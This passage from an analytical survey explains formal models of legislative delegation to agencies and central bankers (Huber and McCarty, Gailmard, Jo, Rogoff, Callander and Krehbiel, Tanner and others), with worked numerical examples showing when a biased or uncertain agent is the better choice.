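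Huber and McCarty call this the compliance effect and distinguish it from the loss of efficiency that errors cause. With a bias of 4, the legislature can get the more capable agency to aim at 2, and its expected loss is 5.5. It can get the less capable agency to aim at 3, and its expected loss is 15. Larger errors account for 4.5 of the 9.5 difference, and weaker compliance accounts for the other 5. If the legislature is deciding whether to amend a program the agency already runs, the errors occur either way and drop out of the comparison, but the compliance effect remains.

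In this model, a legislature should want even a hostile agency to be competent, because a competent agency responds to the law. In Huber and McCarty's example, a legislature controlled by Democrats would do better with capable Republican bureaucrats than with incapable ones.

Huber and McCarty also expect legislatures to pass more laws when agencies are more capable, and they cite some suggestive history. In the decade before the Pendleton Act, each two-year Congress made about 240 changes to the United States Code. The figure rose to about 340 in the following decade and passed 1,300 as the share of federal jobs covered by the merit rules climbed to 80 percent by 1920. They do not claim that this establishes a causal link. The economy and the federal government both grew enormously over this period, which could have led to more legislation even if the civil service had not improved.

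### Looser limits for a more distant agency

Because an agency ignores a cap set too far from what it wants, a legislature may have to set a higher cap for an agency that wants more. The table keeps the expected penalty at 12 and gives the cap that brings the agency's aim as close to 0 as possible. (Where two caps would do this equally well, it gives the looser one.)

| Bias *b* | Best cap, errors up to 3 | Legislature's loss | Best cap, errors up to 6 | Legislature's loss |
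|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.5 | 3 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 10.5 | 4 | 22 |

For the more capable agency, the cap falls as the bias grows to 2, as the ally principle predicts. In this range the legislature can bring the agency's aim to 0, but it needs a tighter cap to do so when the agency is more biased. Above 2, the legislature has exhausted its influence, and the cap rises one for one with the bias. If the lower bound stays fixed, the more biased agency then gets the wider range. For the less capable agency, the cap starts to rise at a bias of only 1.

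Low capacity therefore makes it more likely that the claim about discretion fails. Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004) concludes that standard principles of delegation no longer hold when capacity is low. Jo's *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (2010) finds that the best level of discretion rises with the distance between principal and agent, while the principal's expected payoff falls.

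The claim about appointments still holds, since the legislature's loss never falls as the agency's bias grows. The legislature grants the extra room because the agency would disregard anything stricter, and it would rather have an agency that did not need it. As with expertise, though, the claim applies only to agencies of equal ability. The legislature's loss is 5.5 with the capable agency whose bias is 4, slightly less than the 6 it would lose with the error-prone agency whose bias is 1.

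The 2004 article finds that politicians in countries with weak bureaucracies have little incentive to improve either the bureaucracy or other institutions that policymaking needs, such as courts. One possible reason, based on the formula for the largest pull, is that each reform is worth less without the other. If better courts raised the expected penalty from 12 to 15, the legislature could pull the capable agency's aim by a further 0.5, but the error-prone agency's by only 0.25.

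### Limits that an agency can exceed at a price

Huber and McCarty's model imposes the same penalty for small and large violations. Gailmard (2002), in *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*, studies a cost that grows with the size of the violation. He calls exceeding the limits *subversion*, and has in mind an agency that spends money and political favors to defend itself in court or rally interest groups. The more a policy departs from the statute, the harder it is to defend. The agency again knows the state, and it carries out its choices without error.

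Suppose that exceeding the cap by a distance *m* adds *c* × *m*² to the agency's loss, so that a small *c* means that subversion is cheap. When the cap binds, the agency now settles on a policy between the cap and its own ideal. In the units of the running example, Gailmard's solution gives

best cap = R − *b* − 2*b*/*c*

If subversion is impossibly expensive, the last term vanishes and the cap is R − *b*, as in the basic model. The cheaper subversion becomes, the lower the legislature sets the cap. With a bias of 2 the results are:

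| Subversion cost *c* | Best cap | Share of states where the cap binds | Legislature's loss | Agency's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 8 | 20% | 3.47 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 7 | 25% | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 4 | 40% | 2.93 | 4.27 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 2.40 | 9.60 |

When the agency can break its limits fairly easily, the legislature is better off and the agency is worse off. With a subversion cost of 1, the cap is 4 and the agency goes halfway from the cap to its ideal. In state 6 it wants 8 and chooses 6, which is what the legislature wants. Under the firm cap of 8 it would have chosen 8. It chooses 7 in state 8 and 8 in state 10, so its policy still responds to the facts above the cap, whereas a firm cap would fix it at one level. The agency also bears a subversion cost to get freedom that the legislature would have granted a more obedient agency outright.

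The legislature gains because it adjusts the cap. If it left the cap at 8 when the subversion cost fell to 0.5, its loss would be 3.59, slightly more than with a firm cap. The result also assumes that the agency alone bears the cost of subversion. At a subversion cost of 1, the agency bears an average cost of 2.1, about four times what the legislature gains. If subversion takes staff time away from useful work, the legislature probably loses overall.

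The claims about discretion and appointments both still hold in Gailmard's results. At a subversion cost of 1, an extra unit of bias lowers the best cap by 3, compared with 1 in the basic model. The results differ from Huber and McCarty's largely because the penalties differ. Under a fixed penalty, an agency already far outside the law has no reason to move a little closer to it, so the legislature has to keep the cap near what the agency wants. If the penalty grows with the violation, even a very low cap restrains the agency.

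Gailmard also concludes that an agency gets no authority if its cost of subverting the law is too low. The threshold is 0.25 for a bias of 2 and 1.5 for a bias of 6. His doctoral thesis, *Principal Agent Models of Bureaucratic and Public Decision Making* (2002), which contains a version of the model, gives an example from environmental policy in the early 1970s. Gailmard suggests that Congress turned to lawsuits by private citizens to enforce pollution standards because existing agencies had close ties to opponents of regulation. A judge in a 1971 case said that the aims of Congress must not be "lost or misdirected in the vast hallways of the federal bureaucracy".

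The threshold is less firm than it looks. In Gailmard's solution the permitted range shrinks to nothing at that point, and he assumes that the legislature then decides by itself. Under the same equations, the legislature could do much better by keeping a small range and placing it very low. With a bias of 2 and a subversion cost of 0.2, the agency would exceed a cap of −10 in every state and choose a policy within 17 percent of the one the legislature wants. The legislature would lose only 0.93, compared with 33.3 if it decided by itself. But legislatures rarely enact limits that they expect an agency to break every time, so Gailmard's conclusion may describe them better than this calculation does.

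The thesis also lets the legislature pay to investigate the state before it delegates. In the running example, suppose an investigation reveals whether the state is above or below 0. With firm caps, this information is worth 0.53 to the legislature if the agency's bias is 2 and 4.27 if it is 4, because it lets the legislature set a more accurate cap, and accuracy matters more when the agency is more biased. If investigating costs 1, the legislature does so only when the bias is 4. The range of policies it then permits shrinks from 12 wide to 2 wide. Bias thus reduces discretion both directly and by giving the legislature a reason to investigate.

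In 2024, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended a forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and required judges to decide the statute's meaning themselves. If judges hold agencies to tighter limits and penalize violations more heavily, Gailmard's model implies that Congress should write wider limits. Until it does, agencies working under older statutes would have less freedom. If agencies cannot predict where judges will set the limits, Huber and McCarty's model implies that they will comply less, because moving a little closer to what Congress wanted then does less to reduce the risk of a violation.

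### A boss and a subordinate

An agency can also depart from its leader's wishes because its staff disagree with the leader. Civil servants in a merit system get their jobs through examinations and qualifications, and a new agency head cannot dismiss them for their views. In Jo's model, a subordinate sets an initial policy, and the boss either accepts it or replaces it, which takes a fixed amount of time and effort. Both know the state of the world, so policies can be measured by their distance from the one the legislature would want if it knew the state too. Jo and Rothenberg published a revised version in 2014 as *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy*.

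Suppose the legislature's ideal policy is 0 and the subordinate's is 4. Each person's loss is the policy's distance from their ideal, and overruling the subordinate adds 3 to the boss's loss. The boss accepts any policy within 3 of his own ideal, because changing it would gain him at most 3. The subordinate knows this and picks the policy closest to 4 that the boss will accept.

A boss who agrees with the legislature accepts anything from −3 to 3, so the subordinate chooses 3. A boss whose ideal is −3 accepts anything from −6 to 0, so the subordinate chooses 0, which is what the legislature wants. The legislature should therefore appoint the boss who disagrees with it. Jo calls this the overshooting effect. The boss's views offset those of the staff, and the boss never has to overrule anyone.

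Disagreement helps only in the right amount and direction. A boss at 2 would accept the subordinate's favorite policy of 4, and a boss at −5 would produce a policy of −2. The best boss is on the opposite side of the legislature from the subordinate, at a distance equal to the cost of overruling. The subordinate's exact position does not matter. If the subordinate wanted 8 instead of 4, the best boss would still be at −3, because the boss's tolerance determines the policy.

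The legislature can do worse with an agency whose boss and subordinate both have preferences closer to its own. If the boss is at −1 and the subordinate at 2, the boss accepts 2 and the legislature loses 2. If the boss is at −3 and the subordinate at 4, both are further away, but the legislature loses nothing. Closer preferences also don't always make delegation more likely. Suppose the legislature would lose 2 on average by guessing, as it does when the state is spread evenly from −4 to 4. With a subordinate at 4, it would then delegate if the boss is at −3 but not if the boss shares the legislature's aims.

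Jo shows that the agency cannot always be treated as a single actor with an ideal point between the boss's and the subordinate's. Suppose the boss is at 0, the subordinate is at 4, the cost is again 3, and the agency chooses between two policies. Given 4 and 2, it ends up with 4, because the boss would gain only 2 by changing it. Given 2 and 0, it ends up with 2 for the same reason. But given 4 and 0, it ends up with 0, because the boss would gain 4 by changing 4 to 0. No single actor with an ideal point would pick 4 over 2, 2 over 0 and 0 over 4.

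In the model, the legislature also has a reason to tolerate an agency head's weak control over the staff. Once it has chosen a boss at −3, a reform that cut the cost of overruling from 3 to 1 would move the policy from 0 to −2. The legislature would then want a different boss, and it may find resisting the reform easier than replacing the boss. In the United States, the president nominates agency heads and the Senate confirms them. Jo points out that if the two want different policies, any change in the boss's control is likely to hurt one of them, and that one will oppose it.

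How far the legislature should overshoot depends on how the boss controls the staff. In one of Jo's extensions, the boss only sometimes notices the subordinate's choice. If the boss notices half the time, a subordinate at 4 facing a boss at −3 no longer complies. He chooses 4 and hopes the boss will not notice. The policy is then equally likely to be −3 or 4, and the legislature loses 3.5 on average, more than the 3 it would lose with a boss who shared its aims. The best boss is now at −2, close enough for the subordinate to settle for a policy of 1. If every available boss and subordinate are so far apart that the subordinate would risk being noticed, the legislature does best with the boss and subordinate closest to it.

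In another extension, the boss's loss from overruling the subordinate grows with the distance he moves the policy. The subordinate can then get exactly what he wants by exaggerating. Suppose the boss's loss from policy is the squared distance from his ideal, and his loss from overruling is the squared distance he moves the policy. He will then move any proposal halfway toward his ideal. A subordinate who wants 4 proposes 11 if the boss's ideal is −3 and 8 if it is 0, and in both cases the boss moves the policy to 4. The boss's views have no effect on policy, so a legislature choosing between agencies should look only at the staff.

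## When an agent that disagrees is the better choice

The basic model assumes that a legislature keeps its promises and that its aims stay the same. In practice, majorities break promises and lose elections. An agent with different preferences can then be more useful to the principal than one that shares its preferences, even if the agent knows nothing the principal does not.

### A central banker who worries more about inflation

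The best-known case comes from monetary policy. Rogoff (1985) argued in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does.

A simple version of the model shows why. Let π be inflation and *y* be output, measured in percent above its natural level, which is where output settles when inflation surprises nobody. Society wants to minimize

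π² + *w*(*y* − *k*)²

Here *w* is the weight society puts on output, and *k* is a target above the natural level. Society might have such a target because taxes keep employment lower than it would like. Only surprise inflation raises output:

*y* = π − πᵉ + ε

The term πᵉ is the inflation that workers and firms expected when they agreed on wages, and ε is a shock that averages zero. When prices rise faster than expected, labor becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Time Inconsistency and the Inflation Bias* (2014) teaches the problem with a similar setup.

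The banker sees the shock and chooses inflation after workers and firms have agreed on wages. A banker who puts weight *v* on output chooses

π = *v*(πᵉ + *k* − ε)/(1 + *v*)

Workers and firms can work this out for themselves. Because the shock averages zero, their expectation has to satisfy πᵉ = *v*(πᵉ + *k*)/(1 + *v*), which gives

average inflation = *v* × *k*

Suppose that *w* is 1, *k* is 2 percent and the banker shares society's weight. If everyone expected zero inflation, then in a year without a shock the banker would choose 1 percent, which would cut society's loss from 4 to 2. But workers and firms anticipate this and agree on higher wages. Expected inflation rises to 2 percent, where the banker no longer wants to exceed it. Output is then back at its natural level, and society's loss is 8.

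### How far the banker should disagree

With shocks of variance σ², society's expected loss is

*v*²*k*² + *wk*² + σ²(*v*² + *w*)/(1 + *v*)²

The first term comes from average inflation. The second comes from missing the output target, which no banker can prevent on average. The third is the harm from shocks, which a banker can soften by allowing inflation to rise when output is low and fall when output is high. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 3 percent, the results are:

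| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Variance of output | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 2% | 2.25 | 12.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 2.49 | 11.75 |
| 0.43 (best) | 0.86% | 4.40 | 9.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 5.76 | 10.37 |
| 0 | 0% | 9.00 | 13.00 |

Society always does better with a banker whose weight is slightly lower than its own than with one who shares its weight. A banker who shares society's weight already responds to shocks exactly as society would like, so a small change in that response does almost no harm, and the fall in average inflation more than makes up for it. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.9 cuts the inflation term from 4 to 3.24 and raises the shock term only from 4.50 to 4.51.

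A weight of zero on output is too low, because the banker then keeps inflation at zero and lets every shock hit output in full. A small positive weight noticeably reduces the effect of shocks on output and adds very little to the squared inflation term. In the example, a banker who ignores output is even worse than one who shares society's preferences. Rogoff also concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation.

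The best amount of disagreement depends on the size of the shocks. If their standard deviation doubles to 6 percent, the best weight rises from 0.43 to 0.66, closer to society's. In *Conservative central banks*, Hughes Hallett and Proske (2018) used Rogoff's model to estimate how averse to inflation central bankers should be. They recommended an aversion almost twice society's, but a lower one where output is more volatile.

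### Why a like-minded banker repeats the mistake

The gain in Rogoff's model comes from commitment. If a banker could make a binding promise to keep inflation at zero on average while still responding to shocks, the first term of the loss would be zero, and the rest would be smallest when *v* equals *w*. Society would then do best with a banker who shared its preferences, and would lose only 8.5. Without such a promise, a like-minded banker faces the same temptation as society once wages are fixed, and gives in to it.

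The losses in the table are the same whether only the banker sees the shock or everyone does. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, combine private information with the temptation to create surprise inflation, and ask how much discretion the monetary authority should have. In their economy, everyone agrees on how to measure social welfare, but only the authority knows the state. An unbiased agency gets complete freedom in the basic model, but here an authority that wants exactly what society wants may still need limits, because it may be tempted to surprise people with inflation.

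A conservative banker solves the problem only if the appointment lasts. With the best banker in the example, people expect inflation of 0.86 percent. Once wages reflect this, society would prefer 1.43 percent in a year without a shock, and would overrule the banker if it could. The banker therefore needs protection from being overruled, much as an expert agency needs a promise that the legislature will not overrule it. This protection need not be absolute. In Lohmann's 1992 version of the model, which *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* summarizes, the government can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. The banker then responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones, which reduces the harm from conservatism when it would be greatest.

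If society could instead charge a like-minded banker 2*wk*, or 4 in the example, for each percentage point of inflation, average inflation would fall to zero, the response to shocks would stay right, and society would again lose only 8.5. This suggests that a conservative banker is a second-best solution for governments that cannot use such contracts. But Herrendorf and Lockwood show in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* that conservatism can still help alongside contracts and targets when wage setters learn something about the shock before they agree on wages. The temptation to inflate then varies from year to year, and a contract that cannot cover every case does not remove it.

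Useful disagreement can also be about inequality rather than jobs. In Chang (2022), *Should Central Banks Have an Inequality Objective?*, unexpected inflation affects people differently depending on their nominal wealth. Society in the model gains from a central banker who is less egalitarian than it is, because giving more weight to people with more nominal wealth offsets the bias toward inflation.

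### Laws that nobody can agree to repair

A legislature may also be unable to keep a promise because its members want different things. Callander and Krehbiel (2014), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, study laws whose effects change while their text stays the same. They call this *drift*, which is different from the bureaucratic drift that an agency causes. One of their examples is the American tax treatment of "carried interest", which originally encouraged real estate investment but later let private equity and venture capital managers pay a lower tax rate on their fees.

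Nobody in the model is an expert, because everyone knows what each policy would do now and will see any change in conditions when it happens. Suppose the existing law produces an outcome of 1.5. In the next period, outside events will raise or lower that outcome by 0.5, with equal probability. Because of supermajority rules, a new law needs the votes of both a member who wants 0 and a member who wants 2. The median member, who proposes bills, wants 0.8.

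All the members dislike variation, and all would gain from an agreement to return the outcome to 1.5 after any change. But the agreement would fail, because the member who wants 2 would block the return if the outcome rose to 2, and the member who wants 0 would block it if the outcome fell to 1. An agency that wants 1.5 can restore that outcome without a vote. The supermajority rule that stops the legislature from fixing the law also stops it from taking away the agency's power, so the grant of authority lasts without any further promise.

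The agency that would do this best for the median does not share the median's preferences. Callander and Krehbiel allow the law to set upper or lower limits on the agency's policies. In this example their solution gives:

| Outcome the agency wants | Terms that the median proposes | Median's loss over two periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (same as the median) | none that can pass | 1.23 |
| 1.1 | policy of at least 1.42 | 1.05 |
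| 1.39 | complete freedom | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | policy of at most 1.63 | 0.79 |

The member who wants 2 will not delegate to an agency that wants 0.8 on any terms that change the outcome. She will accept one that wants 1.1, but only if the law stops it from choosing low policies. That limit also stops the agency from fully offsetting an upward change, so the outcome still varies, and she accepts that variation only if the average outcome is above 1.39. The median therefore prefers the agency that wants 1.39, which is just close enough to the member who wants 2 to win her vote without limits.

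The claims about appointments and discretion both fail here for agencies that want less than 1.39. In that range, as the agency's preferences move further from the median's, the median loses less and the agency gets more freedom. Above 1.39, both claims hold. The failure also depends on the voting rule. If a simple majority could amend the law, the median would adjust it in each period and would not need an agency.

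The model is less convincing about how long the benefit lasts, because it assumes the agency's preferences never change. If an election moved those preferences by 0.5 in either direction, an agency that started at 1.5 would produce as much variation as the old law. Agencies do change their positions when presidents change, as EPA did when it tried to withdraw its own soot limit.

### Choosing an agent with the next election in mind

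A majority that expects to lose power has a different reason to delegate. In Sasso (2017), *Three Essays on Delegation*, an incumbent legislator makes policy now, but a successor with other aims may take over before the next period. Nobody can stop the successor from changing the policy, but any change destroys the policy's *quality*, which everyone values equally and only the agent can provide. Sasso's example is marijuana legalization in Colorado and Washington, where an efficient tax system would raise revenue that opponents of legalization might not want to lose.

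Suppose the incumbent wants a policy of 1, has a one-in-four chance of staying in power, and faces a rival who wants 2. If the incumbent keeps the decision, she gets 1 now, but her rival will probably replace it with 2. An agent can prevent this by choosing a policy with enough quality that the rival would rather keep it than replace it. Each unit of quality the agent produces lowers its payoff by 3.

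An agent who wants the same policy as the incumbent chooses 1.33 with a quality of 0.44. The incumbent's gain is that quality minus her squared distance from the policy, which leaves her 0.33 better off in each period than if she had her ideal policy without any quality. An agent who wants 0 dislikes the rival's favorite policy more, and chooses 0.67 with a quality of 1.78. This leaves the incumbent 1.67 better off by the same measure. The rival gains nothing in either case, because the agent provides just enough quality for the rival to keep the policy.

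The incumbent therefore prefers an agent on the opposite side of her from the rival. Sasso finds that, when choosing between two agents, she should pick the one further from the rival, as long as that agent would still choose a policy that both politicians would keep. The agent moderates out of fear of the next government, so a more extreme agent works harder to compromise.

The result depends heavily on how the model treats quality. If the incumbent could choose any agent, she would always want someone more extreme and Sasso's model would have no solution, because each additional unit of quality is no harder for the agent to produce than the last. Real agencies have limited budgets and staff, and an official who strongly opposes the next government might make the policy hard to repeal in ways that do not benefit the incumbent. The insurance argument itself requires only that a successor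 would lose something valuable by undoing the agent's work.

### When both parties want something different from society

Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet (2024), in *On the Optimal Allocation of Policy-Making*, treat society as the principal and ask whether it should leave an issue to the legislature or give it to an executive agency. Two parties alternate in power and control both institutions. The governing party can choose alone from a permitted set in either institution, but in the legislature it can also go outside that set if the other party agrees. The answer depends on how large the parties' shared bias is relative to their *polarization*, the distance between what the two parties want.

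In the running example, one party wants a policy 2 above the state, the other wants 2 below, and each governs half the time. If society wants a policy equal to the state, the parties have no shared bias. The best limits for an agency are then −8 and 8, and society loses 3.47. If the legislature decides instead, with a policy of 0 when the parties cannot agree, society loses only 2.93. In state 1, the parties want −1 and 3, so they do not agree and the policy stays at 0. In state 5, they want 3 and 7, and they settle on 3 or 6 depending on which party governs. Gridlock stops the governing party from pulling policy its own way after small shocks, while bargaining still allows a response to large ones.

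Now suppose society wants 8 less than the state, perhaps because interest groups have captured both parties. In the legislature, the parties always settle on a policy between their two ideals, regardless of which policy would apply if they disagreed. That policy is at least 6 higher than society wants, so society loses at least 36. If an agency must choose −8 in every state, society loses only 33.3. The agency is better even with no discretion, because its mandate prevents the parties from making a deal that hurts society.

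This reverses the claim about when delegation occurs, since society gives issues to the agency when the bias is large. The claim about discretion still holds, because the agency's permitted range shrinks as the bias grows, under mild conditions on the distribution of states. Dovis and colleagues contrast their remedy with Rogoff's because theirs limits what officials may choose without changing the officials' preferences.

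They also find that the parties would not keep the narrow mandate if the bias comes from the parties' own preferences, because both would gain by loosening it. The mandate can survive if the bias instead comes from a strong temptation to create surprise inflation, as long as the parties agree on the mandate before anyone sets wages. Both parties then suffer from high expected inflation, so both want to limit their own choices. Dovis and colleagues think this fits central banks with inflation targets. They would leave more polarized matters, like income taxes and transfers, to the legislature, and note that Congress expanded transfers after the large shocks of 2008 and 2020.

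Unlike Callander and Krehbiel, Dovis and colleagues warn against giving an issue to an agency merely because the legislature is stuck, since the agency's policy will change with the party in power. They cite evidence that fines and violation notices for polluters fell sharply between the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations. In Callander and Krehbiel's model, the agency has stable aims and offsets changes in the world. Which advice applies depends largely on whether the agency's leadership outlasts an election.

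### Does the ally principle survive as a claim about information?

A defender of the ally principle could reply that none of these cases concerns expertise. The principle describes how to use an agent who knows more, whereas the agents in these cases are useful because they are harder to sway, easier to agree on or more afraid of the successor. The models give this reply considerable support. If promises were binding, the like-minded banker would be the best choice. A legislature that could amend its laws by simple majority would not need Callander and Krehbiel's agency. And if Sasso's incumbent were certain to stay in power, she would gain nothing from an extreme agent.

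However, adding expertise to these models does not restore the principle. Suppose that only the central banker can see the shock. Society would lose 17 if it set inflation itself, 12.5 if it appointed a like-minded expert, and 9.95 if it appointed the best conservative expert. Information accounts for 4.5 of the gain and disagreement for about another 2.5. Because a single appointment affects both problems, a government that chose the expert whose preferences were closest to its own would get the first gain but give up the second.

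The reply is therefore right about where the gain comes from, but a legislature can rely on the ally principle only if it can keep its promises. If factories would install cleaner equipment to meet soot limits whatever they expected Congress to do later, Congress would have no reason to prefer an Administrator stricter than itself. But suppose factories invest only when they expect strict limits, and Congress would relax the limits rather than close factories that had not invested. The factories would then have reason to wait. An Administrator who cared somewhat more about health than Congress did, and whom Congress could not easily overrule, would give them a reason to invest.

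## When the agent's bias is unknown

A legislature has to know *b* to set a cap at R − *b*, and a society that wants a somewhat conservative central banker has to know how conservative each candidate is. This information is often unavailable. Congress could not foresee EPA's later Administrators, and candidates for a post have reason to hide views that would keep them from getting it. The legislature then has to write one set of limits for agents it would rather treat very differently.

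### A perfect ally or an agent that always wants more

Suppose that the agent in the running example is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 20. With a bias of 20, it wants a policy of at least 10 in every state, and 10 is the highest policy the legislature ever wants. Under full delegation, the legislature loses nothing if the agent is unbiased and 400 if it is biased. Its average loss is therefore 200, compared with 33.3 if the legislature decides alone.

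Now let the legislature set a cap *c*. The ally chooses the right policy in every state up to *c* and settles for *c* in higher states, which costs the legislature (10 − *c*)³/60 on average. The biased agent chooses *c* in every state, so the legislature loses *c*² + 33.3, just as if it had fixed the policy at *c* itself. Together,

expected loss = ½ × (10 − *c*)³/60 + ½ × (*c*² + 33.3)

Raising the cap slightly above 0 helps with the ally and does almost no harm with the biased agent, because *c*² is tiny. Each further increase helps less and harms more, until the two effects balance where (10 − *c*)² = 40*c*, at a cap of about 1.7. The legislature then loses 9.5 with the ally and 36.3 with the biased agent, or 22.9 on average. No other fixed set of permitted policies does better. The biased agent always takes the highest permitted policy, so banning lower ones would only constrain the ally.

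If the legislature knew which agent it faced, it would give the ally complete freedom and the biased agent none, and its average loss would be 16.7. Not knowing the agent's bias therefore raises its average loss by 6.2.

The cap also makes the exact size of a large bias irrelevant. Any agent with a bias above 11.7 wants more than 1.7 in every state, so a bias of 12 and a bias of 2,000 lead to the same policy and the same loss. Under full delegation, if there were an even chance that the agent's bias was 2,000, the legislature's expected loss would be 2 million.

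The best cap depends heavily on how likely the agent is to be an ally:

| Chance that the agent is an ally | Loss from full delegation | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360 | 0.3 | 31.6 |
| 50% | 200 | 1.7 | 22.9 |
| 90% | 40 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| 99% | 4 | 8.2 | 1.1 |

Even when the legislature is 90 percent sure of its agent, it does worse with full delegation than by deciding alone. With a cap, it gains from delegating at any of these odds.

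The average bias is a poor guide to how useful an agent with an unknown bias is. An agent equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 20 has an average bias of 10, and an agent with a known bias of 10 is useless to the legislature. But the agent with the unknown bias is as useful as one with a known bias of about 6.3, because the cap limits the damage if the agent is biased and preserves much of the benefit if it is not.

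With more moderate biases, the comparison reverses. If the bias is equally likely to be 2 or 8, the best cap is 10 minus the square root of the average squared bias, which is 4.2. An agent with a known bias of 5 would get a cap of 5. The more biased agent runs into the cap in more states, so its bias has more effect on the best cap. The legislature loses 18.7 with the uncertain agent and 16.7 with the one whose bias is known to be 5.

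If the legislature does not know the direction of the bias either, it needs a lower limit as well. Suppose the agent is an ally half the time, has a bias of 20 a quarter of the time, and has a bias of −20 the remaining quarter. The best limits are then about −2.7 and 2.7. Each is looser than the single cap of 1.7 because it restrains a biased agent only a quarter of the time. But the ally is now limited on both sides, to a range 5.4 wide, compared with 11.7 under the single cap. The legislature loses 13.1 with the ally and 40.5 with a biased agent, or 26.8 on average.

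### Letting the agent pick its own limits

A legislature could try to find out the agent's bias by offering several sets of limits and letting the agent choose one before learning the state. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) studies such menus for an agent whose bias has a known direction but an unknown size.

The legislature would like to give the more biased agent a lower cap, but it cannot do this by offering a menu of caps, because that agent wants a high cap the most and would choose the offer meant for the less biased agent. Offering different lower limits does not help, since the more biased agent never wants the low policies.

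The legislature can separate less biased agents from more biased ones by banning policies in the middle. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 2 or 8 and losses are measured by distance rather than squared distance. The best single cap is then 5. In an example adapted from Tanner's, the legislature instead makes two offers. One permits everything up to −2 and everything from 2 to 5, and the other permits everything from −2 to 4.7. The less biased agent picks the offer with the gap because it often wants policies below −2. The more biased agent never wants those policies, so it accepts the slightly lower cap to avoid the gap. Making two offers reduces the legislature's loss of 3.5 by about 0.02.

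The legislature gains from a menu when losses are plain distances, because a narrow gap then does not raise its loss. With squared losses, the added variance raises its loss by more than the lower cap reduces it. Tanner proves that a single cap for everyone is then best, for any number of possible biases and any probabilities, provided that states are evenly spread and unrelated to the bias. The legislature in the running example therefore gains nothing from a menu.

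### Limits for a politician nobody has elected yet

People who write a constitution know even less about the people they are restraining. *Tying the Politicians' Hands* (Laussel and Long, 2019) treats the median voter as the principal and a future politician as the agent. Only the politician will know the state of the world. The politician's bias is equally likely to lie anywhere from −τ to τ (tau), so it is zero on average, but the person elected may still be well to either side of the median voter.

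In the notation of the running example, they find that the best limits are

−(R − τ/2) and R − τ/2

and that the politician should have complete freedom in between. If the bias can reach 4 in either direction, the limits are −8 and 8. The voter then loses 4.4, compared with 5.3 under complete freedom and 33.3 if voters decide for themselves. If the bias can reach 8, the limits tighten to −6 and 6, and the voter loses 14.1 instead of 21.3.

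The permitted range is 2R − τ wide. Laussel and Long conclude that it widens as the voter becomes less certain about the state and narrows as the voter becomes less certain about the politician's bias. The basic model already gives the first result for known biases, and Laussel and Long extend it to unknown ones. The second result is new, and it concerns only uncertainty about the bias, since the average bias stays at zero throughout. By this second principle, a legislature should loosen an agency's limits once it learns that the agency's aims are close to its own, even if it had always expected them to be close on average.

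In this model, a politician whose bias is uncertain always has some freedom. Laussel and Long assume that τ is less than R, so the range is always more than R wide. In the running example, a politician whose bias might be almost 10 in either direction can still choose from about −5 to 5, whereas one with a known bias of 10 would have no freedom. This is because most of the politicians who might win are much closer to the voter than the extreme ones are.

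Laussel and Long's symmetric limits depend on the election being fair on average. If voters expect politicians to lean one way, they think the limit on that side should very likely be tighter. They also leave out re-election, which might restrain a politician without any written limits. Few constitutions contain numbers that a court could simply apply. Laussel and Long find closer parallels elsewhere, such as Canada's upper and lower limits on what pensioners may withdraw from their accounts each year. Members of the World Trade Organization accept upper limits on their future tariffs. The limits averaged around 10 percent, while the tariffs they actually charged averaged less than 4 percent. Such a wide margin makes sense for a limit meant to restrain governments with unusual aims.

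### Guaranteeing some choices and drawing lots for the rest

Laussel and Long's voter knows how likely each bias is. He et al. drop this assumption in an extension of their model of a principal who does not know how likely each state is. In the extension, the principal also does not know the agent's bias, except that it is upward and no larger than some maximum. The bias may depend on the state. The principal chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all combinations of state and bias.

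They prove that the principal should act as if the agent had the maximum bias. The best rule is therefore the lottery they found for a known bias, which guarantees a default, bans the policies just above it and allows a random amount of freedom beyond the ban. If the bias in the running example could be anything up to 10, the default is about −1.8, the ban extends to 1.8, and the legislature's worst expected loss is 67, the same as with a known bias of 10. If the bias can reach only 5, the lottery helps little, lowering the worst expected loss from 25 to 23.8.

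When disagreement is small in low states and grows with the state, the legislature can guarantee more than one policy. Suppose the agent has a known bias of 2 in state −10, rising steadily to 12 in state 10. The best rule then always permits a range of policies starting at −8, and the lottery determines only how far above that range the agent may go. Letting the agent choose freely does little harm in low states, so the legislature doesn't need a gap there. If the bias instead falls from 10 to 5 as the state rises, the best rule again has a single default and a gap.

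The lottery over which policies the agent may choose protects the legislature against mistakes that any fixed rule could cause. If a policy is always allowed, a biased agent may choose it in a state where the legislature wants something much lower. If the policy is always banned, it may be unavailable in a state where the legislature needs it. Under the lottery, neither mistake is certain to happen in such a state.

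He and colleagues also describe a version more like an ordinary approval process. The principal first announces the lowest policy available above the default. The agent then either keeps the default or applies for more freedom, and an application succeeds with a fixed probability. The agent must know the announced policy before applying so that it can tell whether more freedom would be worth having.

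The guarantee is an average over the lottery, so a particular draw can still leave the legislature with a large loss. If the simple lottery described earlier fixes the policy at −5 and the state turns out to be 10, the legislature loses 225.

The worst-case rule also takes no account of how likely the agent is to be an ally. As the maximum bias approaches 20, the default approaches 0 and the ban covers every higher policy that the legislature could want. At 20, the legislature decides for itself. A legislature that knew its agent had an even chance of being an ally would instead set a cap of 1.7 and expect to lose 22.9. The worst-case rule makes sense when the legislature cannot estimate that chance.

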